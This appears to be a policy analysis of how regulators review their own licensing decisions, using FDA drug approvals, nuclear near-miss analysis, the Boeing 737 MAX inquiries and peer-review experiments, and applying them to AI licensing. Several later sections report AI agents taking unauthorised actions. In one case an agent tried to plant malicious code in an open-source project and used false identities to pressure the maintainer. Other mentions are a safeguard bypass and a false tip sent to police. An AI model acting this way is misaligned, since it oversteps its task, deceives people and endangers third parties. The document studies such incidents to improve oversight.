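| 6 April 2023 | The FDA withdraws Makena and its generic versions |

The manufacturer, Covis, accepted that the second trial had not verified the benefit but argued that the trial had enrolled the wrong women. Only 22% of them were American, and 61% came from Russia and Ukraine. They were generally at lower risk than the women in the first trial. This was partly a result of the approval, because American doctors had made the drug standard care and few of their patients would join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

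The FDA's drug centre replied that it had looked for an effect among the higher-risk women in the second trial and found none. Covis then presented a group of 87 high-risk women who seemed to benefit from the drug on a new measure. The centre objected that the company had devised its new analyses after it knew the results. When the centre repeated one of these analyses on similar women from the first trial, it did not get the same result. If a company can choose among many subgroups and measures after seeing the results, it will probably find one that favours its product, so the decision file should fix the main analysis in advance.

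An advisory committee of outside experts voted 15–0 that the second trial had not verified the drug's benefit. Thirteen members voted that the evidence as a whole did not show the drug to be effective, one disagreed and one abstained. Dr Ellenberg, a committee member, said they were "back to square zero", and several members pointed out that a lack of evidence that the drug worked was different from evidence that it did not.

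The committee also voted 14–1 against leaving Makena on sale during a new trial. Covis had argued that a trial would be easier to run if the drug stayed on the market. The patient representative said that if a drug were available, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial, but another member expected patients to distrust a drug the FDA had withdrawn.

By early 2023 Covis was offering to wind down sales over several months so that women could finish their treatment, according to Fortune (2023). The FDA insisted on immediate withdrawal. It said that the drug was no longer shown to be effective and that its benefits did not outweigh its risks, which include blood clots and allergic reactions.

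The 2011 approval may have been reasonable on the evidence then available, but the delays after 2019 are harder to defend. The drug stayed on sale for about four years after the failed trial. The hearing began two years after the proposal to withdraw the drug, and the withdrawal followed half a year later.

Congress changed the rules in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which became law on 29 December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and it must set the trial's conditions, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, by the time of approval. Companies must report progress about every six months and can lose their approval if they fail to pursue the trial diligently. The act also replaced the withdrawal hearing with a shorter process of written explanation, a meeting, an appeal and public comment. Witten notes that the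 new procedure did not apply to Makena because the FDA had already published its proposal.

The law would have solved only some of Makena's problems. The drug's confirmatory trial started recruiting in 2009, before the approval, and still took about nine years. Enrolment targets might have exposed the shortage of American patients sooner, but women would still have been reluctant to risk a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug. The shorter withdrawal procedure would probably have helped most. Other companies' trials had also run late, and an inspector general raised concerns about them in a 2022 audit.

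Safety tests of AI models are surrogates too. The 99% figure for Anthropic's new filter covers only one known technique and doesn't measure the outcome that matters, which is how much help real attackers get from the model. To measure that, Commerce could have required outside teams to spend two months trying to produce working attacks with Fable 5 and with comparable public models. It could have stated beforehand how large a difference in results would bring the controls back.

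Frontier models stay in use for far less than twelve years, so a confirmatory study of one would have to produce results within months. It should also start while access is still limited, because a comparison group is much harder to find once everyone has the model.

### Features of a decision that predict trouble

A regulator with many past approvals can look for features shared by those that later led to problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, did this for all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. HealthDay reports that 183 were conventional drugs and 39 were biologics, which are made from living cells or organisms. The researchers followed the medicines until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years.

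A safety event meant that the FDA withdrew a drug for safety reasons, added a boxed warning (its most prominent kind) or issued a safety communication. Healio (2017) reports three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 communications, affecting 32% of the drugs. The median time to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, so a reviewer who stopped after two years would have missed most of the events.

The researchers then compared the rate of events between drugs with and without each feature, holding the other features constant:

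| Feature known at approval | Rate compared with other drugs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a psychiatric disease | 3.78 times | 1.77–8.06 |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 times | 1.15–4.21 |
| Biologic | 1.93 times | 1.06–3.52 |
| Approval close to the FDA's deadline | 1.90 times | 1.19–3.05 |
| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.46 times | 0.24–0.87 |

The low rate after short reviews contradicts the idea that fast decisions are careless. Perhaps the FDA finishes quickly when an application is strong and raises few questions. Approvals close to a deadline are more suspicious, because officials may have run out of time to ask questions.

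A safety event does not prove that the approval was a mistake. A boxed warning can make a good drug safer, and the FDA withdrew only three of the 222. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took later safety action on 36 of them (69%). This is more than twice Downing's 32%, but the study also counted ordinary new warnings, which make up most of its total. Of the 33 drugs whose approvals the FDA later converted to traditional ones, 26 had a safety action (79%), compared with six of the 11 that left the market (55%). The difference could be chance, but the figures give no reason to think that the drugs with safety actions were the ones the FDA should have refused.

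The finding about deadlines comes from an older and more disputed study. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and the agency has promised to decide most applications by set dates. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before these dates had more safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter acknowledged them but said the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the others.

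That is about 13 drugs, compared with the four or five that a 5% rate would have produced. The conclusion depends on those eight or nine extra cases, and a few wrong dates could weaken it considerably. Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern, which makes the conclusion more credible, although the two samples overlap for 2001 to 2005.

Neither result shows that deadlines cause mistakes. Difficult applications take longer, so they may reach the deadline more often, and they may also involve more dangerous drugs. A reviewer can test this by comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved just after it. If difficulty is the whole explanation, the later drugs should do at least as badly. If they do better, the extra time probably helped.

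The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If time pressure causes bad approvals, the authority should allow more time, and it has to decide what happens to an application when the authority misses a deadline. If late approvals are only a sign of difficult cases, more time may not help, but officials could still use lateness to decide which products to monitor most closely.

An AI authority could record similar features in each decision file, such as the number of days left in the testing period, the share of tests the developer ran itself and any objections from testers that officials overruled. A reviewer could later check whether models that the government tested for the full 30 days under the June executive order caused more trouble than those it tested for less time. At ten frontier releases a year, though, it would take 22 years to collect as many cases as Downing had, so the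 authority will need to learn from smaller and more frequent events.

### How nuclear regulators use near misses

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes and the reactor was undamaged. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators there made a similar mistake and took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half of the core melted. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned colleagues after the first event, but the operators in Pennsylvania never received the warning.

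That year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its accident sequence precursor programme, which estimates how close such events came to damaging a reactor's core. The law requires plants to report certain failures, usually within 60 days. Analysts pick out the reports that might matter and assess each one with a risk model of the plant. The model lists the safety systems that would have to fail before the core was damaged, and how often each one fails. Analysts set the probability of failure to 1 for any system that failed and leave the rest at their usual values. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, given what happened.

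Imagine that a plant loses its connection to the grid. It has two diesel generators, each with a 3% chance of failing, and the first one does not start. To damage the core, the second generator would also have to fail, then a backup pump (10%), and then the operators' attempt to restore power in time (30%). The conditional probability is

1 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0009,

or nine in 10,000. If both generators had started, the same calculation would have given 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 27 in a million.

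The method also works for hidden faults. Suppose the plant never lost grid power, but an inspector found that one generator had been broken for 60 days. If the grid fails once every 50 years on average, the chance of losing it in those 60 days was about 0.33%. Multiplying this by the extra danger from the broken generator (0.0009 minus 0.000027) gives an added risk of about three in a million.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million. If the probability is at least one in a thousand, the event is a significant precursor and the agency reports it to Congress. The NRC also makes quick estimates of this probability to decide whether to send a special inspection team. In the example, the hidden fault and the loss of the grid would both be precursors, but neither would be significant.

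These estimates are only as accurate as the risk model. The example assumes that the two generators fail independently. If the same maintenance error had affected both, the chance that the second would fail might be 30% instead of 3%. The conditional probability would then be nine in 1,000, and the event would be a significant precursor. Analysts have to estimate such shared weaknesses from limited data, and human error is even harder to model.

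The model may also leave out the failure that matters. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The standard models did not cover this kind of damage, so specialists had to estimate separately how likely the lining was to burst. The NRC eventually put the added chance of core damage at about six in 1,000.

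Adding up the estimates also overstates the risk, because the model still assigns the usual chance of failure to a generator that worked. If two generators each fail 3% of the time, independently, the estimated chance that both fail will on average be nearly four times too high. The estimates are therefore better for comparing events and finding weak systems than for calculating how often reactors will melt down.

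Even so, the programme gets information from years without an accident. The zero-event calculation treats all those years alike, while a precursor analysis distinguishes years when nothing went wrong from years when only one pump prevented a disaster.

### The US definitions of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and testing of advanced AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The practices define two kinds of event, using the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI).

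A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator set on their task or on human oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried an imminent or "reasonably foreseeable" risk of one, according to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review.

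These definitions measure how close an agent came to escaping control, while the NRC measures how close a plant came to a disaster. An agent that sends an unauthorised but harmless email could cause a control incident, and that incident might itself be a near miss in the usual sense, since it caused no serious harm but could have. The words "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" also require judgement and have no numerical threshold, so two laboratories could classify the same event differently.

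In July, Britain's AI Security Institute observed an agent working on a cybersecurity exercise try to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The agent used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Although the refusal prevented serious harm, this would almost certainly be a control incident under the US definitions, because the agent had already gone beyond its task.

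The definitions also leave out events that matter for licensing. An agent's action counts as instructed even if the instructions were hidden in a web page by an attacker, and so does a model's answer to someone who has bypassed its safeguards. The bypass that led to the June restrictions would not qualify as a control incident or a near miss, because Amazon's researchers told Fable 5 what to do. A reviewer of release decisions would need another category for misuse.

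Investigators may not know at first which category applies. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by a security company, an agent's intent is usually unclear when an incident happens, but investigators can see which credentials it used. A sensible report would therefore record the agent's actions first and let investigators add the cause later.

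### What an AI precursor estimate would need

An AI precursor programme could use the definitions to select events, but it would still need a defined disaster, a list of the barriers that remained in each case, and an estimate of how often each barrier fails. Core damage in a nuclear reactor is a single, well-defined outcome, whereas an AI authority would need to define several, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals or the release of a dangerous virus, each with its own barriers.

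The agent in Britain could have caused serious harm only if the maintainer accepted the code, it spread before anyone noticed, and it damaged something important. Nobody has good data on any of these three steps. Suppose careful experts put the chance of acceptance between 1% and 30%, of spreading between 5% and 50%, and of serious damage between 1% and 20%. The conditional probability of serious harm then lies between five in a million and three in 100. By the NRC's standards, the event could be a minor precursor or far above the level for a report to Congress.

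Experiments could narrow some of these ranges. A laboratory that has kept the model, its software environment and the logs can run the agent again from just before it took the unauthorized step, whereas nobody can repeat a reactor accident. If the agent takes that step in 200 of 1,000 runs, the chance of it doing so from that point is about 20%. The October practices call for laboratories to keep most of this material, and suggest replaying an incident to check whether stronger controls would have caught it.

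ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May complained that AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. This is a serious obstacle to explaining a single event, but less of a problem for estimating how often such events occur, because repeated runs measure the variation. But a model may behave differently if it recognises the test, and the laboratory cannot rerun the maintainer's decision. It could ask other maintainers, with their consent, to review similar code in a controlled exercise.

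The probabilities would also become outdated much faster than those for pumps and generators. A filter that stops 99% of attacks in June may stop far fewer in September, after attackers have studied it. A new model may get around barriers that held against the old one. The authority would have to re-estimate the probabilities for the main barriers with each generation of models and date every figure.

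The basic data are still missing. NIST (2026) describes repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment, including incident monitoring. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency also plans to examine what information organisations should share about incidents. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a standard report covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. If such reports also listed the barriers that remained, an authority could use them to make rough precursor estimates.

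Even without a probability, the list of barriers would help reviewers judge a licensing decision. If a safeguard that the authority had required stopped the event, that is evidence for requiring it. If only an alert stranger prevented the harm, the authority should ask why none of its licence conditions prevented it.

### How reporting incentives distort the counts

The number of reported incidents depends on how many occur, how many the developer notices and how many it discloses. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents, notices 80 and reports 60, while another has 200, notices 50 and reports 20. The second looks three times as safe although it had twice as many incidents. The same problem affects trends, because a developer that installs better monitors will report more incidents even if its models have not become more dangerous.

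The totals for 2026 are uncertain. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October. Its writer, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, puts the true number at more than 80 by his own count. He sells protection against such incidents and does not list his cases, so the higher figure needs independent checking.

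Incident rates vary even more, because they depend on what the denominator includes. The British institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Lebanon24 reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The British rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, but the test conditions differed too much for the rates to show which agents were more dangerous. The institute's testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do, while the laboratory's total may include many evaluations in which an agent had little chance of doing damage. A useful rate would count only runs in which an incident was possible and be reported with a list of the safeguards that were on.

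Delays in detecting and reporting incidents make recent months look safer than they were. The TechRadar article lists a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one from May. A reviewer who counted July's incidents at the end of August would have missed the Philadelphia case. The authority should therefore wait several months before comparing periods, or estimate the number of missing reports from past delays.

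Developers also have reasons not to investigate incidents too closely. The October practices call for them to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses, beyond any reports the law requires. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the new definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. They advise companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction, which can keep the findings out of court. A company that follows this ordinary legal advice may share less of what a regulator needs.

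Developers would report fewer near misses if an authority held each one against their next application. Aviation regulators in the United States have long tried to avoid this problem by letting pilots report safety problems in confidence to a system run by NASA. The FAA also generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. This produces many more reports, but not a reliable count of safety problems, because pilots who want protection from a penalty have an extra reason to file. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies more on compulsion. It imposes legal reporting duties and stations inspectors at each plant.

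Reports from victims offer a partial check on a laboratory's disclosures. About half of the incidents in the TechRadar article reached an outside party, whose logs the agent could not alter. If outsiders documented 20 incidents and the laboratory had reported only 12 of them, it would have disclosed about 60% of the incidents visible from outside. It could have disclosed a much smaller share of the incidents that never left its own systems, since nobody else would have noticed them.

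## Internal audits and independent inquiries

An auditor can review a licensing decision even if its outcome is unknown, by examining how officials reached it. Follow-up trials and near-miss reports, by contrast, depend on something happening after the decision. Audits work for refusals as well as approvals, because officials should keep a file on both. Auditors can tell whether the process was sound, but not whether the decision was right.

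### File audits

An auditor takes a sample from a list of all decisions of one kind. For each decision, the auditor compares the evidence in the file with the law and guidance in force when the decision was made, since officials could not have followed rules that came later. The auditor also looks for departures from normal procedure, such as a new analysis after the planned one failed, an objection that a senior official overruled, or a meeting without minutes. A departure may be justified, but the file should explain it. The auditor then recommends changes, which the agency accepts or rejects.

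The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) audits the FDA, including its accelerated approvals, which rest on a substitute measure of a drug's benefit. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025) covers 24 of the 278 drugs that the FDA's drug centre had approved this way since 1992. The auditors chose ten because interviewees had called those approvals concerning, and drew the other 14 at random from the remaining 268. They checked whether the FDA had kept to the original plan for analysing the trials, whether its staff or outside advisers had objected, and whether the file recorded its meetings with the company.

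All three approvals that raised concerns were among the ten that the auditors had picked on purpose, so the audit does not show that one in eight of all accelerated approvals is troubling. The random sample is a better guide to the rest, and none of its 14 drugs raised concerns. But the sample is small, and by the formula for a clean record, up to 19% of the other 268 approvals, or about 50 drugs, could still have similar problems.

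The most controversial of the three was Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that the FDA approved in June 2021. Its maker, Biogen, had run two identical trials to test whether it slowed patients' mental decline, and stopped both early when an interim analysis suggested that it would not. The final data then showed a benefit in one trial but not in the other. FDA staff worked with Biogen to explain the difference. FDA staff then analyzed, outside the original plan, how much the drug reduced amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain.

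FDA staff supported three different decisions on Aduhelm. The statisticians wanted to refuse the drug, two other offices favoured a traditional approval, and three senior directors favoured the accelerated approval that the FDA eventually granted. Ten of the 11 members of an outside advisory committee had voted that the successful trial was not primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA never asked the committee whether the drug was suitable for accelerated approval. Three of its members resigned in protest.

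The file also had large gaps. It documented five meetings between the FDA and Biogen from July 2019 to July 2020, while congressional investigators counted at least 40. The FDA's internal reviewers could not establish the number because the agency had no "clear record". Across all 24 drugs, the auditors found references to 152 meetings, and 24% of these had neither minutes nor a summary. An auditor who relied on the files alone would have greatly underestimated how closely the FDA had worked with Biogen.

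Biogen ended Aduhelm's confirmatory trial and stopped selling the drug in 2024, so the trial will not establish whether the approval was right. Two other drugs that reduce amyloid plaques have since received traditional approval, one of them after a trial confirmed that it helped patients. This somewhat supports the FDA's theory that removing plaques helps, but it does not justify changing the analysis after seeing the results.

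The second drug, eteplirsen, treats a fatal muscle disease. The FDA's review team concluded that the drug's effect on a muscle protein was too small to predict a benefit, but the head of the drug centre overruled them. He argued, among other things, that without an approval the company would lack the money to continue its research. The commissioner upheld his decision in 2016. The FDA later approved three similar drugs with similar effects. A reviewer of one of them did not think the evidence met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. A study of eteplirsen's outcomes alone would not show this effect on later decisions. An AI authority could set a similar precedent if it approved one model with a weak safeguard and the next developer asked for equal treatment.

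The third was Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth that the FDA withdrew in 2023. Before the approval, several FDA reviewers had doubted that a confirmatory trial was feasible. An auditor who read the file in 2011 could have warned of the recruitment problems years before the trial failed.

The FDA accepted HHS OIG's recommendation to document its meetings properly, but rejected its recommendation to define when a council of senior officials must advise on a difficult application. The FDA argued that requiring the council's advice would waste members' time and could disqualify some of them from deciding a later appeal. The auditors replied that only three drugs in their sample had raised concerns, so the burden would be small. HHS OIG closed both recommendations on 18 May 2026, listing the one on meeting records as implemented and the one on the council as unimplemented.

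The audit was also slow. The inspector general announced it in August 2021, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval*, and published it 41 months later, after Aduhelm had left the market. An audit of AI decisions could be much faster because there are so few. An auditor could read the entire file on each of the four US decisions of June 2026 instead of sampling.

### Duplicate review

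An audit can show that officials followed their procedure, but another team following the same procedure might have decided differently. To measure how often this happens, an authority can give the same case to two panels that do not see each other's conclusions. By contrast, the European Commission's internal review panels for mergers examine a draft the case team has already written.

The best-known tests of duplicate review come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In 2014 its chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. After some authors withdrew, the committees disagreed on 43 of the remaining 166 papers (26%). The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers, about 10% of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become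 More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that a second run of the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

In 2021 both committees accepted 99 of the papers, and they split over another 203 (23%). Each committee accepted about 200 papers on average, so the other committee rejected about half of its choices. The 23% figure looks better mainly because it includes hundreds of papers that both committees rejected. If two committees had each accepted 23% of the papers by lottery, they would still have disagreed on only

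2 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 35%.

The committees disagreed less often than the 35% expected from a lottery, but their disagreement rate was closer to 35% than to zero. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite conclusions.

Cortes and Lawrence reanalysed the 2014 data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and concluded that the inconsistency came from the subjectivity of reviewers' scores. They also traced 680 rejected papers to where their authors later published them. Higher scores predicted more citations among these rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. The reviewers could therefore recognise weak papers but could not rank the good ones. Licensing authorities can seldom check their refusals this way, because a refused model usually cannot be released elsewhere.

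Disagreement between panels measures inconsistency and sets a minimum for the error rate. If each case has one right answer, at least one panel is wrong whenever they disagree. In 2021 the two committees made 1,764 decisions between them and disagreed on 203 papers, so under that assumption at least 11.5% of the decisions were wrong. The error rate could be much higher, because the panels can agree and both be wrong.

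Suppose two panels each judge 100 AI models and get 10% wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 18 models on average. But they might rely on the same cybersecurity test, which misses a dangerous ability that ten of the models have. Both panels would then wrongly approve all ten and never disagree, even though their error rate is still 10%. An authority can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by letting the second panel choose its own tests and include people from outside the agency.

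With few cases, the disagreement rate is also imprecise. If two panels disagree on two of a year's ten frontier models, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 3% to 56%. The authority would learn more from the reasons for each disagreement. One panel may have given more weight to the benefits of release, which is a political choice, or noticed a flaw in a test that the other overlooked.

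### The Boeing 737 MAX

An inquiry examines one decision in much more depth than an audit and can collect evidence that was never in the regulator's file. The inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX are among the most thorough reviews of a regulator's approval. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 as a new version of a design it had first approved in 1967. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Another MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

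Software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots, activated on both flights. The first two safety issues in the FAA's later review of the aircraft were that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it could issue its command repeatedly.

In June 2019 the FAA set up an international team to review how it had certified the flight controls. The team had an independent chair, Christopher Hart, and 28 other members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA's representatives had not worked on the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes several ways in which information about MCAS failed to reach the people who needed it:

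- Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. It did not update some of the certification documents to match.
- None of the documents that Boeing submitted evaluated MCAS as one complete function. The relevant information was spread over many separate papers.
- The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The team heard signs that some of them had worked under undue pressure.
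- The FAA office that supervised Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the design. The team concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not assess it independently.
- A decision during certification removed MCAS from the draft manual for pilots. As a result, the FAA group that decides what training pilots need did not fully know what it did.

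In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this FAA training group. The government prosecuted only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

An ordinary file audit could have missed most of this. The FAA's rule for new versions of old designs required Boeing to show that the parts it changed or affected complied with the regulations. The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, but that it did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes or how pilots would react to them. Hart wrote that compliance with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety". AI developers also release new versions of existing models and add tools that let a model act on its own. An authority that tested only the changes could miss a danger that comes from the combination.

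#### The risk estimate after the first crash

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had to decide whether to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for regaining control, and the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December, FAA staff estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct the MCAS flight-control software.

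The estimate assumed a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft flying for decades, but fewer than 400 were in service at the time, so the case for grounding was weaker than it sounds. If the risk was the same for every aircraft in every year, the estimate implied only about a 1% chance of another crash in the three months before the Ethiopian one. Officials may have thought they had time to wait for the new software. Whether a 1% chance of killing more than 100 people was acceptable is a separate judgement that a decision file should state.

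The Ethiopian crash was also evidence that the estimate was too low. If the true risk had been ten times as high, the chance of a crash in those months would have been about 10%. The crash therefore made the higher estimate ten times as likely as before, relative to the original one. To judge whether officials should have seen the error earlier, a reviewer has to examine their assumptions, particularly about pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the crews on both flights had not reacted as Boeing assumed in its safety analysis. It recommended that the FAA review how it analyses risk after a fatal accident.

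#### The House investigation and the 2020 law

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the design, development and certification of the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. It held five hearings, received about 600,000 pages of records, conducted two dozen official interviews and heard from whistleblowers. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the committee also concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from its customers, pilots and the FAA.

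The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan. But the international team, which had no stake in American party politics, had already found that the FAA did not understand MCAS well enough to assess it. The two inquiries differ more on the reasons. The international team described poor communication and too few specialists, while the House staff described concealment and a regulator too close to Boeing. The House staff based these claims on internal records and whistleblowers, whereas the international team had spent two weeks on compliance documents at Boeing.

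In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input. It also requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and forbids managers to interfere with their work. The law protects whistleblowers at manufacturers and limits what the FAA can delegate before it has reviewed the critical parts of a design. These provisions address many of the failures that the inquiries found, but changes inside Boeing took longer. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that senior managers and other employees still saw the company's safety culture very differently.

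### Outcome bias

The House report starts with Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the Ethiopian crash. A public inquiry should show the harm a failure caused, but starting with it makes it hard for readers to ask whether the approval was reasonable given what the FAA knew in 2017. The report also calls the fact that a compliant aircraft crashed twice "clear evidence" of a broken system. The crashes are strong evidence of a problem with this aircraft, but even a good certification system would occasionally approve a dangerous design. The evidence against the FAA's system comes mainly from the records and testimony.

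Psychologists have measured how strongly an outcome affects people's judgement of a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a man with a heart condition whose doctor chose an operation. Success would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the surgery. Twenty students rated this and similar decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the doctor's decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

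The students knew the odds, so the death should not have changed their view of how risky the operation had been. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them afterwards, and seven said that outcomes should not count, yet these seven still gave higher ratings when the operation succeeded. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, up from 0.2 to 0.5 in the original, and it also appeared among people who said that outcomes should not matter.

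People's ratings of a decision also depended on how the rejected option would have turned out. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Someone reviewing a refusal to license an AI model could make the same mistake. If a rival model with the same abilities later proves harmless, the refusal will look worse than it was, even if officials had good reason to worry.

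In a third experiment, students became less willing to let a fellow student choose for them after that student had lost two card draws, even though the loser had chosen better than the winner. Both had drawn first from a deck with an unknown mix of cards and then switched to an ordinary one, which makes sense after a loss but not after a win. An authority that promoted or dismissed officials based on the results of a few cases could also end up rewarding luck.

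Keeping the outcome from reviewers is a better approach than only warning them about the bias. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) tells its staff to consider what people knew at the time before giving feedback on a decision. This is good advice, but the people in the experiments agreed with the principle and still could not follow it.

The easiest way to avoid hindsight bias is to review every decision on a fixed date soon after officials make it, before any outcome is known. For older cases, someone outside the review team can remove the outcome from the file, along with names and dates that would reveal it. The files should include decisions that ended well, or reviewers will assume that every case ended in disaster. Reviewers should also guess the outcome of each case. If their guesses are much better than the officials' original forecasts, the files probably still contain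 clues to the outcomes.

A review body cannot hide the outcome of a famous case, such as the withdrawal of Fable 5, from its reviewers. It could instead write two versions of a case file about an invented company, one in which the model later causes serious harm and one in which it does not, and give each version to different reviewers. The difference between the two groups' ratings would show how much the outcome affects this kind of judgement. The larger the difference, the more cautiously the body could treat its verdict on the real case.

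Reviewers should learn the outcome at some point, because it can be evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result may suggest that the decision-maker knew of a danger and did not disclose it. Reviewers can first record their judgement without knowing the outcome, then learn it and explain any change in their judgement. If their only reason for a change is that the case ended badly, the first judgement should stand.

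### The independence of auditors

A common objection to internal review is that agencies investigating themselves will find little. The accelerated approval audit could be an example. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) notes that the audit found procedural anomalies but no malfeasance or systemic problems. The FDA may have done most of its work properly, but the auditors also limited what they could find. They did not assess whether the FDA's decisions were appropriate, and they looked only at approvals, so they could not have discovered whether the FDA was refusing too many drugs.

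An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides direct evidence that auditors' incentives matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of the measurements repeated. They reported in 2013 that the auditors became 80% less likely to state falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and that the factories reduced their pollution. The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most.

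US inspectors general work inside a department but report to Congress as well as to its head, and they have found serious problems. In October 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA lacked an effective way to staff and target its supervision of companies that approve parts of their own designs. The FAA certified the 737 MAX 17 months later, and the international team found similar weaknesses in 2019. In 2022, the Department of Health and Human Services' inspector general reported that more than a third of the accelerated drug approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials had passed their original completion dates. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, had spent over $18 billion on those drugs in four years.

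The 2015 audit of the FAA shows that an auditor can find a problem and still fail to get it fixed in time. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reports that agencies carry out roughly 70% to 80% of its recommendations within four years. This is its own count, and agencies may accept the easy recommendations and reject the ones that would limit their discretion. For example, the FDA agreed to keep better records of meetings but rejected the council's new role.

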